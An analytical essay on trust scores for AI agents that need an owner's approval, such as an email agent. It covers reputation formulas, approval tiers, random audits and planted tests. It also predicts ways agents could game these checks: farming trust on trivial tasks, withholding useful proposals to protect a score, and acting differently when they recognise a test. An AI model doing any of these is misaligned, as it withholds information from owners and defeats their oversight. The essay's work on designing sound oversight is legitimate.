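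*TrustGuard* (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005) penalizes a decline in behaviour instead of adding weight to every failure. Its score combines the latest rating with the average of past ratings, then adds a share of any improvement or subtracts a larger share of any decline. Suppose the latest rating and the history each have a weight of 0.5, and the share is 0.1 for an improvement and 0.9 for a decline. A trader whose rating falls from 0.95 to 0.50 then scores 0.32, while one who improves from 0.50 to 0.95 scores 0.77. A trader who stays at 0.95 scores 0.95, because the asymmetry doesn't affect steady behaviour.

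That would catch an agent whose work suddenly gets worse overall. It would do little about one leaked contract among 49 good lunches. The rule doesn't account for how much each action matters, so the latest rating would still be 0.98 and the score would fall only from 1 to 0.97.

### Larger credit for larger stakes

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated a market in which some sellers were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones. They compared Beta counts with Basic Trunits, a system in which a seller needs enough trust units to cover the value of each sale. The seller loses those units by cheating and gains more units by dealing honestly. The table gives a cheating seller's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's.

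| Cheater's strategy | Beta counts | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat on a random half of sales | 63% | 0% |
| Be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones | 126% | 35% |
| Cheat from the start, then open a new account | 229% | 292% |

Under Beta counts, cheating at random was less profitable than honesty, but cheating only on large sales was more profitable. Scaling the stake to the sale made that strategy unprofitable. Each result comes from one simulated run, although Kerr and Cohen say the results varied little between runs. Exploiting new accounts worked against Basic Trunits because each new account received some free units. An owner who controls her agents' accounts can prevent this.

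Scaled credit still leaves the problem Kerr and Cohen call surplus trust. A seller who has earned more units than his honest business needs can cheat with the extra ones without hurting that business. If a contract required fifty units and each lunch earned one, the email agent could qualify by confirming fifty lunches, even though that would show only that it can confirm lunches.

Some penalties also come too late to matter. A seller who plans to leave the market no longer needs a good reputation, and any seller can keep cheating until the first complaints arrive. In the simulation, those complaints took 14 days to arrive, and an email agent could send hundreds of messages in that time.

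### Separate scores and small beginnings

Keeping a separate score for each task prevents an agent's record on lunches from counting towards its score on expense reports. Schachter first tried a single score per agent and found that agents with good records on routine work would carry out new, risky actions without asking. He now considers separate scores essential.

A category can still mix lunches with contracts, and his check on each action's stakes may not separate them. Two factors in the check's score, (1 − trust) and uncertainty, shrink as the record grows. After 24 lunches approved without changes, an email with the highest possible stakes scores 0.003. In one of his examples, an email to a publisher has that score, and the agent sends it after a delay unless the owner cancels. After 85 lunches, the high-stakes email scores 0.0003, below the 0.0004 of a routine support ticket that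 his agent handles without asking. A fixed reliability requirement for high-stakes emails would not weaken as the record grows.

Schachter also halves the stakes of an action that matches a "known pattern", such as a monthly invoice from the same vendor for a similar amount. His description of a match could cover an invoice on which someone has changed the bank details.

The owner could score contracts separately, but evidence builds up more slowly in a narrower category. By the earlier calculation, an agent would need about 150 straight approvals to show that it can handle contracts, which would take more than six years at two contracts a month. The agent also shouldn't be able to avoid the wait by passing the work to a more trusted agent. AWS prevents this by giving a delegated action the lowest tier of any agent in the chain.

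Economists have studied a more gradual approach. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's intentions. They jointly decide how much to put at stake, and each can then cooperate or betray the other. They start small and learn about each other over time, at a speed that depends on the terms. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) describes an outcome in which trustworthy and untrustworthy partners can quickly be told apart, unlike in the first paper.

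Small initial stakes limit the loss if a partner betrays early, but a patient partner may wait for larger ones. Suppose an untrustworthy partner can betray only once and values a gain next month at 90% of the same gain today. If the stakes double each month, waiting is worth 1.8 times as much as betraying now. If they grow by 5% a month, waiting is worth slightly less, so the partner has no reason to wait. Nothing suggests that software values later gains less, so slow growth is a better test of competence than of intentions. An incompetent agent does not delay its mistakes until the stakes are high, so small tasks can reveal its incompetence if they require the same skills as the large ones.

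### Actions without a verdict

So far, every bad action has eventually lowered the score. But once the agent sends email without asking, most of its actions get no verdict. Suppose it has just earned that right with twelve approvals and then sends 200 emails, of which 20 are bad. The owner hears about four of the bad ones. Under Schachter's weights, the score depends heavily on how the software counts the other 196 emails.

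| How the software logs the 200 emails | Alpha, beta | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores them all | 13, 1 | 0.93 |
| It counts the 4 complaints only | 13, 9 | 0.59 |
| It counts the 4 complaints, and silence as approval | 209, 9 | 0.96 |
| A reviewer who makes no errors judges every email | 193, 41 | 0.82 |

Counting silence as approval would give the agent a higher score than it started with, even though one email in ten was bad. Counting only complaints would be too harsh on a good agent, because the first complaint would lower its trust to 0.81 and end its right to send at once, whether it had sent ten good emails or ten thousand.

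AWS automatically scores the outcome of every tool call, using signals such as retries and human overrides. This keeps the score up to date, but software can confirm that an email was sent more easily than it can judge whether the email should have been sent.

Rejected actions create a different gap in the evidence. If an agent sends an email without review, the owner can look at the evidence about it later, but if she dismisses a draft, nobody finds out how the client would have responded. If she was wrong to dismiss it, the score counts her error as the agent's.

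*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies this second condition, in which a learner gets feedback only on the items it accepts. The name comes from a toy example, which *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) sets in a packaging plant. The learner decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it, and can find out whether it is good only by tasting it. A learner that wrongly concludes that all speckled apples are rotten will never taste another speckled apple, so nothing will correct the mistake.

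The usual remedy is to taste some apples that look bad. Most known methods choose them at random, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that a learner doesn't need randomness. If one of the rules it is considering is always right, and those rules are not too complex, its total mistakes grow only slightly faster than the square root of the number of apples. With 100 times as many apples, it would make a little over ten times as many mistakes, so its error rate would fall.

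The owner could do the equivalent by occasionally sending a draft she would normally dismiss. This makes sense if she doubts the draft's tone, but not if it may leak a contract, since a leak does far more harm than a bite of a bad apple. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner who can also choose which item comes next. The owner can do this to some extent by running her trials on internal memos.

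### The restricted tier

An agent needs an "extended clean record" to leave Schachter's Restricted tier. But the record consists of verdicts on proposals, and an agent in that tier may not make proposals. As his rules stand, the agent can leave only when its old verdicts have faded.

A good agent can easily fall into this tier. Suppose the owner either approves a draft unchanged or dismisses it. With the double penalty, one dismissal among the agent's first four drafts is enough. Three approvals and one dismissal give counts of (4, 3), so the trust score is 0.57 and the uncertainty is 0.29, both below the limits. With equal weights, it would take two dismissals in four drafts.

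| Agent's approval rate | Chance of Restricted within four drafts, double penalty | Chance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 19% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 34% | 5% |
| 80% | 59% | 18% |

The trap comes from combining a heavy early penalty with a tier that produces no evidence, and other designs avoid it. Nomotic's least trusted agents need a person's approval for every action, but they can still propose actions and gain trust when those succeed. Weber and Taneja also start each skill with a stage in which the agent only observes, but a person's authorization is enough to end that stage. The agent then writes drafts in a sandbox, and a supervisor reviews each one before it takes effect.

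The lowest tier in the AWS design has the opposite problem. An agent there can only read and list, and if it does this well enough, it gains permission to write. Its reading record is weak evidence that it can write safely, so the rules require a mild form of trust farming. AWS limits the risk by having people approve high-risk actions at the next tier.

### How agents and reviewers may respond

A heavy penalty could also change which actions an agent proposes and which ones a person rejects. No published experiment appears to have measured either effect at an approval gate, so these are predictions from the rules.

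An agent trained to maximize its score should avoid any proposal that would lower the score on average. Under Nomotic's 5 to 1 rule, that means any proposal with less than an 83.3% chance of success. Suppose the email agent is 80% sure that a client has overpaid. The owner would probably want to know, but the agent would score higher on average if it said nothing about the payment and confirmed another lunch instead.

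Under Beta counts, a score-maximizing agent would become more cautious as its score rose. With Schachter's double penalty and a long record, a proposal raises a score of 0.85 on average only if the owner is at least 91.9% likely to approve it. At a score of 0.95, the threshold rises to 97.4%. If approvals and rejections had equal weight, the threshold would equal the score. Schachter's system also lets agents consult one another, and a dismissed proposal affects only the agent that made it. The agent could therefore avoid the risk of a penalty by answering other agents' questions and never proposing anything.

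These predictions hold only if the agent can respond to its score. An agent whose training and instructions don't involve the score has no reason to protect it, so keeping the score out of both would be a simple precaution.

The reviewer sees the consequences more directly. Under the invented moving average from earlier, dismissing a draft just after the agent earned autonomy would leave the owner with 38 more drafts to approve. If each takes a minute, she may prefer to let a mediocre reply go out. Under Schachter's rule, she could rewrite half the draft and approve it, which would change neither count and let the agent keep its autonomy. In either case, the failure would go unrecorded because the penalty for a rejection is so heavy. Separate buttons for stopping the action and for counting it against the agent would remove the pressure to avoid rejecting drafts.

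### Random audits and planted tests

The owner can get some of the missing verdicts by auditing a random sample of what the agent did alone. If she checks 50 emails and 10% of all its emails are bad, she has a 0.5% chance of finding no bad ones. If 1% are bad, the chance is 61%, so an audit this small can reveal a poor agent but can't confirm that an agent is very good.

*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses random checks for a similar purpose. Its software learns when a rule of thumb can replace an expert, but it can check the rule only by asking the expert anyway. It does this at random, using a method adapted from Helmbold and colleagues, and counts errors separately for each kind of action because some are much more common than others. The owner has the same reason to sample lunches and contracts separately. If she audits 5% of everything, she has only a 5% chance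 of seeing the one contract that went wrong.

Audits work badly if the software treats unaudited actions as successes. Suppose a person later catches 5% of the bad actions that Nomotic's software allows. Each caught action lowers the agent's score by 0.05 and each uncaught one raises it by 0.01, so a bad action raises the score by 0.007 on average. For bad actions to lower the score on average, the ratio of penalty to reward must exceed (1 − c) / c, where c is the chance of catching a bad action. If c is 5%, the ratio must exceed 19.

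This argument for a heavier penalty doesn't depend on how much harm an error does. However, the owner can avoid the problem by scoring the agent only on the audited sample, where good and bad actions have the same chance of being included. Complaints could still trigger an immediate demotion, but adding them to the sample would make the agent look worse than it is.

Planted tests can cover dangerous cases that rarely come up in ordinary work. The AWS framework adds artificial cases, each with a known correct response, to a small share of an agent's traffic. It checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones, which is easier to verify than the wording of a reply. For the email agent, the owner could invent two clients with nearly identical names and see which one gets the contract. The test doesn't measure tone, and it is informative only if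 the agent treats the invented clients like real ones.

Weber and Taneja recommend planted checks for the reviewer, because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. The owner would need quite a few of these checks to estimate her catch rate. If she caught 15 of 20 planted bad drafts, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%.

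Planted cases could also give an agent a way out of the Restricted tier. The agent could answer old client emails in a sandbox, where nothing reaches a client, and the owner could compare its drafts with the replies she sent. The comparisons would give her a record on which to base her decision, and a bad draft would waste only the time she spent reading it.
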